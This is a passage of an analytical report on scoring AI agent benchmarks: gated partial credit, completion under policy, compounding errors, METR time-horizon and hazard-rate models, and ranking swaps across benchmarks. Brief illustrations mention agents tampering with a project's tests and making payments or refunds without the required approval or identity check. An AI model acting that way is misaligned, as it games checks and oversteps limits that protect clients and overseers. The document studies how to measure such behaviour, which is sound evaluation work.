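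Vrdoljak and colleagues report that failed blockers reduced the scores of 274 of the 3,495 runs (7.8%) and failed gates set another 80 (2.3%) to zero. The best models lost the most because they had more marks to lose. Without these penalties, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher and GPT-6 Astra 2.9 points higher, but the order of the seven models would have stayed the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max would have earned almost nothing on the runs where they failed a gate, even without the penalty.

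The effect on a single task can be much larger. On a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a program that manages queues of background work, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, near the bottom of the overall ranking, averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues call this the clearest case of gates catching behaviour that ordinary tests would reward. Someone choosing a model to maintain Asynq would want to know this but couldn't learn it from the overall ranking.

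Gates lose some of their force when evaluators average over runs. A gate stops good work in the same run from making up for a breach, but averaging lets good work in other runs make up for it. Suppose Agent E earns 90% of the marks in every run but breaks a gate in one run out of twenty, which reduces that run's score to zero. Agent F always earns 85% and never breaks a gate. E averages 85.5% and ranks above F, but if the gate protects customers' money, F may well be the better choice.

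The word "gate" also covers rules with different purposes. In *Agents' Last Exam*, according to Snorkel AI, a run scores zero if required files are missing, the output is unreadable or the result is in an invalid state. These failures make the work unusable, but a missing file is usually harmless. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, some gates protect the project's own tests from tampering, which makes them closer to rules against misconduct. A buyer can't work out how often an agent does damage from a total that mixes both kinds of failure.

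A score with a minimum of zero cannot rank a harmful run below an idle one. An agent that deletes a client's records and an agent that never starts both get zero, although the client would much prefer the second. Designers could allow negative scores, but they would then have to decide how many completed jobs make up for one deleted database. Reporting the number of harmful runs separately avoids that decision.

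### Completion under policy

*ST-WebAgentBench*, a benchmark for agents that work through websites, uses a measure called completion under policy. A run counts only if the agent finishes the task and breaks none of the policies that apply to it. If $y_m$ is 1 for a completed run and $v_m$ is the set of violations in that run, then

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} y_m\,\mathbf{1}[v_m = \varnothing]$$

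This means an agent that violates any policy gets no credit. The airline agent that skipped the identity check would fail despite changing the booking correctly. An agent that refused every request would also fail, although it would score perfectly on compliance alone.

Separate accuracy and compliance figures limit the rate of completion under policy but don't determine it, because violations may have occurred in successful or failed runs. If both figures for GPT-5.5 on τ-bench describe the same runs, its rate is between 73.1% and 79.5%. The lower figure applies if all its violations occurred in otherwise successful runs. For GPT-5.2 the limits are 55.1% and 60.3%, so GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead on this measure, even though its safety score is slightly lower.

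For a company that wants work done within its rules, completion under policy is a better headline figure than plain success. Like other pass rates, however, it doesn't show what happened in the runs that don't count. Two agents could both score 75%, but one might ask for help in the remaining quarter of its runs while the other issues wrong refunds. Evaluators still need a count of violations, broken down by severity, to tell the two agents apart.

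### Thresholds need gates

Under a threshold rule, a run passes if it earns enough of the marks. *Vibe Code Bench* requires 90% for a workflow, and *Claw-Eval* requires 0.75. Runs with small mistakes can pass, but so can runs with a serious one, because only the total counts. Suppose a task has twenty equally weighted criteria, and one of them requires a manager's approval before a payment. An agent that pays without approval but does everything else right earns 95% and passes at either threshold.

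Adding gates corrects this. If $q$ is the share of marks earned, $\tau$ is the threshold and each $g_h$ is 1 when the run satisfies gate $h$ and 0 when it doesn't, a combined rule is

$$\text{pass} = \mathbf{1}[q \ge \tau]\,\prod_h g_h$$

With $\tau = 0.9$ and a gate on the approval, a run can still pass if the agent chooses an awkward file name, but not if it makes the payment without approval. Setting $\tau$ to 1, or making every criterion a gate, turns the rule back into strict scoring.

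So strict scoring and gated partial credit differ largely over how many criteria should be able to fail a whole run on their own. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has gates on only 14 of its 100 tasks. The usual objections to strict scoring still apply to the criteria a gate covers, since a trivial breach lowers the score as much as a serious one and one mistaken verdict can fail a good run. Having few gates limits that damage and makes it easier for someone to check each gate carefully, which is hardly practical for Harvey's lists of about sixty criteria.

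Gates catch only what their designers anticipated, so they would have missed most of the wrong numbers that Scale AI's researchers put into documents.

### Who sets the severity

Scoring harm separately still requires someone to decide what counts as a violation and how bad each one is, and these decisions can change the score as much as the agent's behaviour does.

The Princeton severity scale gives some errors less weight than the judge's instructions imply. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe ratings of 6 to 8 as "high", with exposure of personal data as an example. But Narayanan and colleagues treat ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, with a weight of 0.5, and give the full weight of 1 only to ratings above 8. Suppose an agent exposes someone's data in 4% of its tasks and the judge rates every case 7. The agent's safety score is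 0.98. If errors labeled "high" got the full weight, the score would be 0.96 and the measured risk would be twice as large.

The researchers acknowledge that a model judge has its own reliability problems and plan to compare its judgments with people's. The judge, GPT-4o, is also much older than several of the models it evaluates. A count of specific events, such as payments made without approval, would be easier to check than a severity rating but would cover fewer kinds of harm.

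Another objection is that safety scores may add little information beyond accuracy. In the Princeton University tracker, the five agents with accuracy above 70% broke rules in 1–6% of tasks, while the three below 30% did so in 14–33%. This is partly because some errors, such as a wrong refund, both break a rule and fail the task. A buyer choosing between a weak agent and a strong one would probably make the same choice on either score. The relationship is weaker among strong agents. One with 66.5% accuracy had a compliance score of 0.96, slightly better than the 0.94 of an agent with 79.0% accuracy, though differences this small may again reflect only a few runs.

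Publishing many scores also makes it easy for developers to pick a flattering one. The tracker has six headline columns: accuracy, overall reliability, consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. Four of the fifteen agents lead at least one column. The leader on robustness has an accuracy of only 50.3%, but its developer could truthfully advertise it as the most robust agent on the tracker.

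More measures also mean more formulas that can contain errors. The first version of outcome consistency gave zero to any task with mixed results, so nine successes in ten counted as no more consistent than five. Several outside readers noticed the error, and the researchers corrected it before final publication. The readers could find it because the method was public, which is a good reason to publish the results for individual runs along with the summary scores.

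Narayanan and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from trial to real use. These minimums protect against selective reporting only if the organisation sets them before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wants the agent approved can choose a severity scale and limit that the agent meets. Zieky and Perie similarly advise examiners to decide beforehand which kind of wrong decision is worse.

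## Do errors multiply as a workflow gets longer?

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. It will complete 100 steps without a mistake in $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its runs. Arguments about strict scoring often use this calculation because it suggests that a good average becomes a poor pass rate when the job is long enough. But real agents' errors are far from independent, and the calculation can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

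### From step accuracy to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. With an accuracy of $p$ per step, the chance of completing $n$ steps, $p^n$, falls to a target rate $s$ when $n$ reaches

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

To have a 50% chance of getting every step right, an agent with 90% accuracy per step is limited to about 7 steps, compared with about 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises average accuracy by less than one percentage point but allows a task ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress appear to slow even while the length of task agents can complete is growing quickly.

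### One average, many pass rates

The formula needs independent errors, and an average doesn't show whether they are. Take a task with ten equally weighted criteria, each of which the agent meets in 90% of its runs. The partial-credit score is 90% in every row of this table:

| How the failures fall | Full passes |
|---|---|
| Every run fails exactly one criterion, and each criterion fails equally often | 0% |
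| Failures are independent | 35% |
| One run in ten fails all ten criteria, and the others fail none | 90% |

More generally, let $a_j$ be the share of runs that meet criterion $j$. The strict pass rate $S$ then has these limits:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_j (1 - a_j)\Big) \;\le\; S \;\le\; \min_j a_j$$

The share of runs that pass every criterion can't exceed the pass rate of the criterion the agent meets least often, which sets the upper limit. That share is lowest when no two failures fall in the same run. The share of failed runs then equals the sum of the criteria's failure rates, and subtracting that sum from 100% gives the lower limit.

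Someone who knows only the partial-credit score $P$ and the number of equally weighted criteria, $m$, can still say that

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - m(1 - P)\big) \;\le\; S \;\le\; P$$

This range widens as the checklist gets longer. With ten criteria, a partial-credit score of 99% means a strict pass rate of at least 90%. With a hundred criteria, the strict pass rate could be 0%, because every run could miss one criterion. The 37% in the opening example is therefore one possible value between 0% and 99%.

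### Twenty-seven checkpoints that behave like three

*OSWorld 2.0* shows that an agent's errors within a task can be far from independent. Its best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks. If the agent had met each of about 27 checkpoints independently at its average rate of 54.8%, it would have completed about one task in 11 million ($0.548^{27}$).

Its successes must therefore bunch together. One way to measure the bunching is to calculate how many independent parts, each met 54.8% of the time, would produce 20.6% full passes:

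$$\frac{\ln 0.206}{\ln 0.548} \approx 2.6$$

The same calculation gives between 2.0 and 2.9 for all nine configurations in the benchmark's main results, even though their strict pass rates range from 2.8% to 20.6%. This suggests that the number of checkpoints is a poor guide to how often agents will finish, although the figure only describes the totals and doesn't mean that the tasks have two or three parts.

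Failures bunch together partly because some tasks are harder than others, which also keeps pass^k above the average success rate raised to the power k. Some of the bunching probably arises within runs, because an agent that misreads one receipt may also get several later entries wrong. Runs that score zero also contribute, because each one puts a whole checklist of failures in a single run. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of the tasks and MiniMax M3 on 45%.

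Longer tasks are still harder to finish. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and every model scored zero on longer ones. Partial scores stayed high on the longest workflows, so the strict rate fell much as the multiplication argument predicts, although it was far higher than it would be if checkpoint failures were independent. Length explains only part of the failure rate, since these agents failed more than three-quarters of even the shortest tasks.

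The effect of length also depends on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. Average credit for software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but for document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Average credit would stay level if longer tasks only added steps with the same chance of error, so the parts of the longer software tasks must have been harder to get right, perhaps because each depended on more of the earlier work.

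### A half-life for agents

The independence assumption also appears in forecasts of how long a task agents can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the human task length at which it succeeds half the time. The paper fits a curve to each agent's results and reports that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon refers to the time a person would need, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish faster than people.

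Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, provided it hasn't already failed. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If the hazard is a constant $\lambda$, the success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

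This is the calculation with $p^n$ again, with minutes in place of steps. The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, $T_{50} = \ln 2/\lambda$. Setting $S(t)$ equal to another success rate $p$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is how Ord explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work.

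Ord saw the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. This would support the reasoning behind strict scoring. But METR's data record only whether each run succeeded, not which subtasks did.

### METR's figures and the missing 99%

The 80% horizon has tended to be shorter than a constant hazard predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with a predicted 19 minutes. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR figures of 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon, compared with a predicted 44 minutes.

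Current horizons are much longer. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

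Blockchain News reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos in May 2026. If the hazard were constant, its 50% horizon would be about 9.6 hours. That month, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. If METR gave this warning because Mythos's 50% horizon had passed 16 hours, the model's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

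METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be highly sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks are impossible to pass, no agent can reach 99%. Someone planning to run an agent unsupervised has to extrapolate from the success rates METR does measure, and the estimate depends heavily on which curve they use.

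### A hazard that seems to fall

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with time:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^k}$$

Here $c$ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, rises if $k > 1$ and falls if $k < 1$. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With $k = 0.6$, agents do better on very long tasks than a constant hazard predicts, but their high-reliability horizons are much shorter. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours:

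| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant hazard | Horizon with a Weibull curve, $k = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

According to Ord, METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. The data don't show which curve is right at the 99% level. So a claim that an agent can work for a week is compatible with very different views of how much it can do without supervision.

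A falling curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in 2025, even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the other half, and both hazards are constant. Its average success rate is 51% on 40-minute tasks and 46% on 80-minute tasks. With a single constant hazard, doubling the length would reduce 51% to 26%. The overall hazard appears to fall because most of the successes at longer lengths come from the easier tasks.

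METR's results show such differences. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve alone, if it has the log-logistic or Weibull form, cannot rule out a hazard that rises during a task. Zhao therefore uses repeated runs to look for one. With a constant hazard, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of an equally difficult two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. If the hazard falls during a task, failure is less likely in the second hour of the long task than in the first hour of a new run, so two short runs are less likely to both succeed than one long run is to succeed. If the hazard rises, the two short runs are more likely to succeed.

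Zhao applied this test to two overlapping releases of METR's data, with about 42,000 and 24,000 runs. None of the main analyses found a statistically clear fall in the hazard for any model. In the older release, the five strongest models all showed a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs from different batches. The same comparison in the newer release showed a rise for three of the five models with enough data. But when Zhao used only tasks whose lengths came from timing people, none of the ten strongest models in that release showed a clear rise.

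The test makes strong assumptions, including that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. METR never observes the same task at several lengths, so the apparent rise could instead mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time a person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and then climbs. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

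The horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of how long an agent can safely work alone.

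### Errors that lead to more errors

Experiments that score every step show more clearly what happens inside a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

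The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when all the earlier answers were correct, which they attribute to the length of the text. It fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models lost less accuracy as the text got longer, but they were no better at handling the inserted errors.

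Self-conditioning lowers average accuracy but cannot lower the strict pass rate. A full pass in this experiment requires every step to be right, so a run has already failed by the time its first error can affect later steps. Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time until its first mistake, and 50% of the time afterwards. It completes 60% of its runs without an error, the same as if mistakes had no effect on later steps, but its average accuracy falls from 95% to 86%. Someone who saw the 86% and assumed independent errors would predict a strict pass rate of only 22%.

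When one error leads to others, we should expect more runs to pass every subtask than the average accuracy suggests. The average is also an unreliable count of separate mistakes, since one slip may account for most of the lost marks. Khanal and colleagues describe an extreme form, the meltdown, in which an agent's choice of tools abruptly becomes disorganised. This happened in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models they tested, partly because those models attempted more ambitious strategies.

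Newer models may be less prone to self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering showed no sign of it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one turn. At a required accuracy of 80%, GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. If the errors were independent, that would be about one error in 9,800 additions for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly detect. These were the leading models of 2025, and the additions are much simpler than office work. However, Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks.

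### Checking and repair

The $p^n$ calculation assumes that every error is permanent. In most office work an agent can reopen a file and correct it, and a grader that checks only the final result won't count the corrected mistake. If the agent in the opening example caught and fixed half of its errors, its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 61%. If it fixed nine in ten, the chance would be 90%.

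Checks also help when they come between stages. Suppose someone divides the 100 steps into ten stages of ten, with a perfect check after each stage and one chance to redo it. A stage succeeds on a single attempt 90.4% of the time and within two attempts 99.1% of the time, so the whole job succeeds 91% of the time, even though the agent is no more accurate at any step. In practice the gain will be smaller, because checks miss errors, repeated attempts may fail for the same reason, and some actions, such as sending a payment, cannot be redone.

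People may do better than agents on long tasks partly because they correct their mistakes. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he notes that combining the results of people with different abilities could produce the same pattern. Kwa and colleagues likewise attribute much of the growth in agents' horizons to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

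Repairing errors can improve an agent's strict pass rate, but only if the agent notices them. Every model whose behaviour *OSWorld 2.0* analysed devoted less than 7% of its activity to recovering from errors and repairing them. This doesn't show how many errors the models could have fixed, because some may have gone unnoticed. Raising the step limit from 150 to 500 barely changed the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed.

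### Thousands of records in one document

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026), from NVIDIA, makes the most direct comparison of average accuracy with full completion. It gave open models long documents, some with hundreds or thousands of records, in which every record needed the same simple operation: arithmetic, sorting lists of identifiers, looking up variables or rearranging tables. The study varied the difficulty, format and length, and checked every output record exactly.

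At the longest setting, a document had about 65,000 tokens of input and needed about 61,000 tokens of output. Each model processed 240 such documents:

| Model | Record accuracy, shortest documents | Record accuracy, longest documents | Longest documents with every record correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% | 55.4% | 41 of 240 (17.1%) |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3% | 44.1% | 11 of 240 (4.6%) |
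| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.1% | 13.8% | 0 of 240 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 71.9% | 3.6% | 0 of 240 |

DeepSeek's results are close to those of Claude Opus 4.8 on *OSWorld 2.0*, even though DeepSeek had far more items to get right. If errors were independent, an average accuracy of 55.4% would make even a hundred correct records in a row practically impossible. But accuracy varied widely between operations. On the longest documents, DeepSeek got 96.1% of arithmetic records right but only 26.2% of table transformation records, so most of the documents it got entirely right were probably arithmetic.

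A single slip, such as skipping a record, can also count as hundreds of failures if the grader matches answers to inputs by position. The grader did this when a document's records had no numbers, and otherwise matched answers by record number. Suppose a model omits record 501 of 1,000 and gets the rest right. If the records are numbered, its record accuracy is 99.9%. If they aren't, every later answer is one place out and its accuracy is about 50%. Strict scoring fails both documents. Partial credit scores the unnumbered one far lower, although the model made the same mistake in both and an employee who noticed the gap could fix either one quickly.

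Willette and colleagues found that models often kept performing the operation correctly after losing their place. In the sorting task, for example, they produced correctly sorted lists of the wrong identifiers. The experiment deliberately left out planning and recovery, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so the completion rates probably understate what the models could do with reasoning and time to check. For long batches of records, the researchers recommend stable record numbers, smaller chunks and saved checkpoints, which let someone find a missing record and rerun a small part of the job.

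## How much do model rankings change?

Average accuracy can be far above the strict pass rate without changing which model comes first. Average accuracy is $P = S + (1 - S)f$, where $S$ is the strict pass rate and $f$ is the average credit in failed runs. If $f$ were the same for every model, the model with more full passes would always have the higher average accuracy. Rankings change only when $f$ differs between models, for instance when one tends to miss a single detail and another gets whole jobs wrong.

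Several benchmarks publish enough scores to show how often rankings change. Below, two models "swap" if each leads the other on at least one score. Ties don't count.

### Three scores for the same banking work

*Bank-World* repeats every task eight times, so the same runs provide an average, a strict pass rate and a measure of consistency. Rupawalla built two simulated banks, with customer records, loan agreements, policies and correspondence, and set 25 tasks in each. In the single-turn tasks, the agent gets one assignment, such as dividing a partnership's assets among three partners, and no further instructions. In the multi-turn tasks, it assists a simulated relationship manager who supplies missing information, grants or refuses approval, and sometimes changes the instructions partway through. Four models attempted all 50 tasks, for 1,600 runs in total.

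The average score, which Rupawalla calls mean reward, gives partial credit subject to hard gates. In all single-turn tasks, the gates include reaching the right main decision and completing the required actions, which together account for 50–60% of the weight. The multi-turn tasks also have gates, and half their reward comes from program checks and half from a rubric.

| Tasks | Model | Mean reward | Strict pass rate | pass^8 |
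|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 32% |
| Single-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 0% |
| Single-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 24% |
| Single-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 4% |
| Multi-turn | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.538 | 44.0% | 8% |
| Multi-turn | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.510 | 36.5% | 4% |
| Multi-turn | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.439 | 42.5% | 20% |
| Multi-turn | Grok 4.7 | 0.426 | 36.5% | 0% |

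On single-turn tasks, Sol leads on all three scores. Gemini is second on mean reward, third on strict passes and last on pass^8, which requires all eight runs of a task to succeed.

Gemini drops under strict scoring because it misses lesser requirements more often than Opus. In the published verdicts, Gemini got both the main decision and the required actions right in 105 of its 200 single-turn runs, compared with 88 for Opus. But it missed a lesser requirement in 28 of those 105 runs, while Opus did so in only 4 of its 88. Runs with such a miss still earned about 90% of the marks on average, so the misses barely affect mean reward, but strict scoring counts each of those runs as a failure. On a task about reimbursements for hail damage, Opus passed all eight runs and Gemini passed one, yet their mean rewards were 1.000 and 0.912.

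Gemini was more consistent than its last place on pass^8 suggests. It passed seven of eight runs on six tasks but did not pass all eight on any task. The one failed run in each of those six tasks earned between 80% and 96% of the marks. If those six runs had passed, Gemini's strict pass rate would have risen by only three points, to 41.5%, but its pass^8 would have risen from 0% to 24%, level with Opus. Gemini is also ahead of Grok on pass^4, 12.9% to 6.0%, and falls behind only when $k$ is 7 or 8.

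On multi-turn tasks, Opus leads on mean reward and strict passes, but Sol leads on pass^8. This swap is less sensitive to $k$, since Sol is already ahead on pass^2, 36.3% to 29.6%. Sol passed five tasks every time and never passed eleven others, leaving nine with mixed results, compared with sixteen for Opus. Sol also rarely earned partial reward, doing so in only 3 of its 200 multi-turn runs, compared with 31 for Gemini. As a result, Gemini has a higher mean reward than Sol despite fewer full passes.

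A model can even have the most full passes on a task without leading on its main parts. In one multi-turn task, a customer has sold a truck, and the agent must repay the loan, divide the remaining money and report accurately whether the bank has released the title. Opus handled the money correctly in all eight runs but reported the title status accurately in only four. Sol handled the money correctly in two runs and the title report in eight. Grok led on neither part, with six and five, but passed the whole task four times. Opus and Gemini passed it only twice each because they failed other requirements in some runs where they got both parts right, and Sol never passed it.

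### Nine configurations on long desktop jobs

*OSWorld 2.0* lists nine configurations, which differ in the model used and whether it can send several actions in one step. The scores are for the June 2026 release, so they don't include the latest models.

| Configuration | Strict pass rate | Partial-credit score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.4 |
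| Claude Opus 4.8, one action | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action | 13.9% | 49.1% | $35.8 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.3 |
| MiniMax M3, one action | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.4 |
| Kimi 2.6, one action | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.6 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, one action | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.8 |

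The nine configurations form 36 pairs, and four of those pairs change order between strict passes and partial credit. GPT-5.5 is fifth on strict passes but second on partial credit, so it changes places with three Claude configurations. The fourth swap is between the two versions of Opus 4.7. All four swaps are within the top five.

Four of the 36 model pairs change order between the two scores, and all four are among the top five models. Those five form only ten pairs, so 40% of the comparisons among the leaders depend on which score is used. Adding more weak models would lower the overall percentage without making the leaders' order more stable.

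The four configurations involved in these swaps are within 0.6 points of one another on partial credit, while their strict pass rates range from 13.0% to 18.5%. The partial-credit gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is therefore too small to rank them, although Opus 4.7 with several actions finished noticeably more tasks.

The choice of score affects which model looks like better value. When partial work counts, GPT-5.5 costs about $52 per task's worth of credit and Opus 4.7 with several actions costs about $69. Per completed task, GPT-5.5 costs about $196 and Opus 4.7 about $185. A buyer who can use partial work would save about 25% with GPT-5.5, but one who needs finished work would pay slightly less with Opus.

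### Close fields and a stable one

Swaps are more common in *ClawForge*, where Lai and colleagues tested seven strong models on 362 command-line tasks. Strict pass rates ranged only from 35.9% to 45.3%, and partial-credit scores from 74.0% to 82.4%. Nine of the 21 pairs of models swap order between the two measures, about the same proportion as among the top models on *OSWorld 2.0*.

Eight of the nine swaps are between a Claude model and an OpenAI model. The two Claude models had the highest strict pass rates, but their failed runs averaged 56–61% of the marks, compared with 65–70% for the four OpenAI models. This pattern looks more like a difference in how the models fail than random reshuffling.

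Even the ranking under all-subtasks-correct scoring depends on the mix of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 17 more tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the highest partial-credit score. Opus led by a combined 29 tasks in two categories, filling gaps in unfinished work and repairing wrong records. It trailed by a combined 12 in two others and tied in the remaining two. A benchmark with fewer repair tasks and more of the tasks GPT-5.3-Codex handled well could have reversed their order.

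The scientific workflows in *FrontierChallenge* provide a case of stability. The top five configurations by average score have the same order on strict passes, apart from two ties:

| Configuration | Average score (out of 100) | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9 | 20.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.6 | 20.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.5 | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.9 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 84.7 | 15.5% |

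Within a single science, the leader often changes with the scoring method. Sol had the highest average in quantum chemistry, analytical chemistry and life science, but another model had the most full passes in each. These leads are small, though. In quantum chemistry, Grok 4.6 passed 12 of 20 tasks and Sol passed 11. In analytical chemistry, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed one of 23 tasks and no other model passed any.

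### Allowing one miss

A small change to the strict rule can also reorder models. Panavas and colleagues rescored *HANDBOOK.md*, their benchmark of office work under long company policies, so that a run with one failed criterion still passed. The comparison covers the models in the June 2026 release, before Claude Fable 5 joined the leaderboard.

| Configuration | Strict pass rate | One miss allowed | Failed runs that were near misses |
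|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 21.9% | about 46% | about 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | about 32% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, default effort | 18.9% | about 41% | about 27% |

Opus 4.8 at default effort goes from slightly behind GPT-5.5 to well ahead because more than a quarter of its failed runs missed exactly one criterion, compared with about one in eight for GPT-5.5 (last column, calculated from the other two). Lower in the ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at default effort also passes several models that beat it under strict scoring.

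The lenient ranking has stronger support than the strict one. Each configuration made 260 runs. GPT-5.5 leads default Opus by about seven runs under strict scoring, but Opus leads by more than 20 when one miss is allowed. The larger lead doesn't make the lenient score the right one to use, since the missed criterion could be the approval that the whole policy exists to enforce. The tolerance is also uneven, because one miss is a third of the shortest rubric (3 criteria) but less than 4% of the longest (27).

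OpenAI models' failed attempts came closer to completion in *ClawForge*, while Opus's came closer in *HANDBOOK.md*. The two results don't contradict each other, because the model versions, wrappers and tasks all differ. But they mean that nobody can use the way a developer's models tend to fail on one benchmark to convert average scores into strict pass rates on another.

### One bad task against hundreds of good ones

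The largest ranking change in these tables comes from a scoring rule that weights extreme failures very heavily. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* examined eight models with results on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks where agents try to make programs run faster. GSO counts the tasks where the agent's solution is correct and at least as fast as an expert's. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, with a floor of 0.001.

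The audit applied SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results and found that 11 of the 28 model pairs were in a different order from SWE-fficiency's official ranking. The two rankings come from different tasks, so scoring alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The two benchmarks' official rankings already disagreed on nine pairs before the rule was changed.

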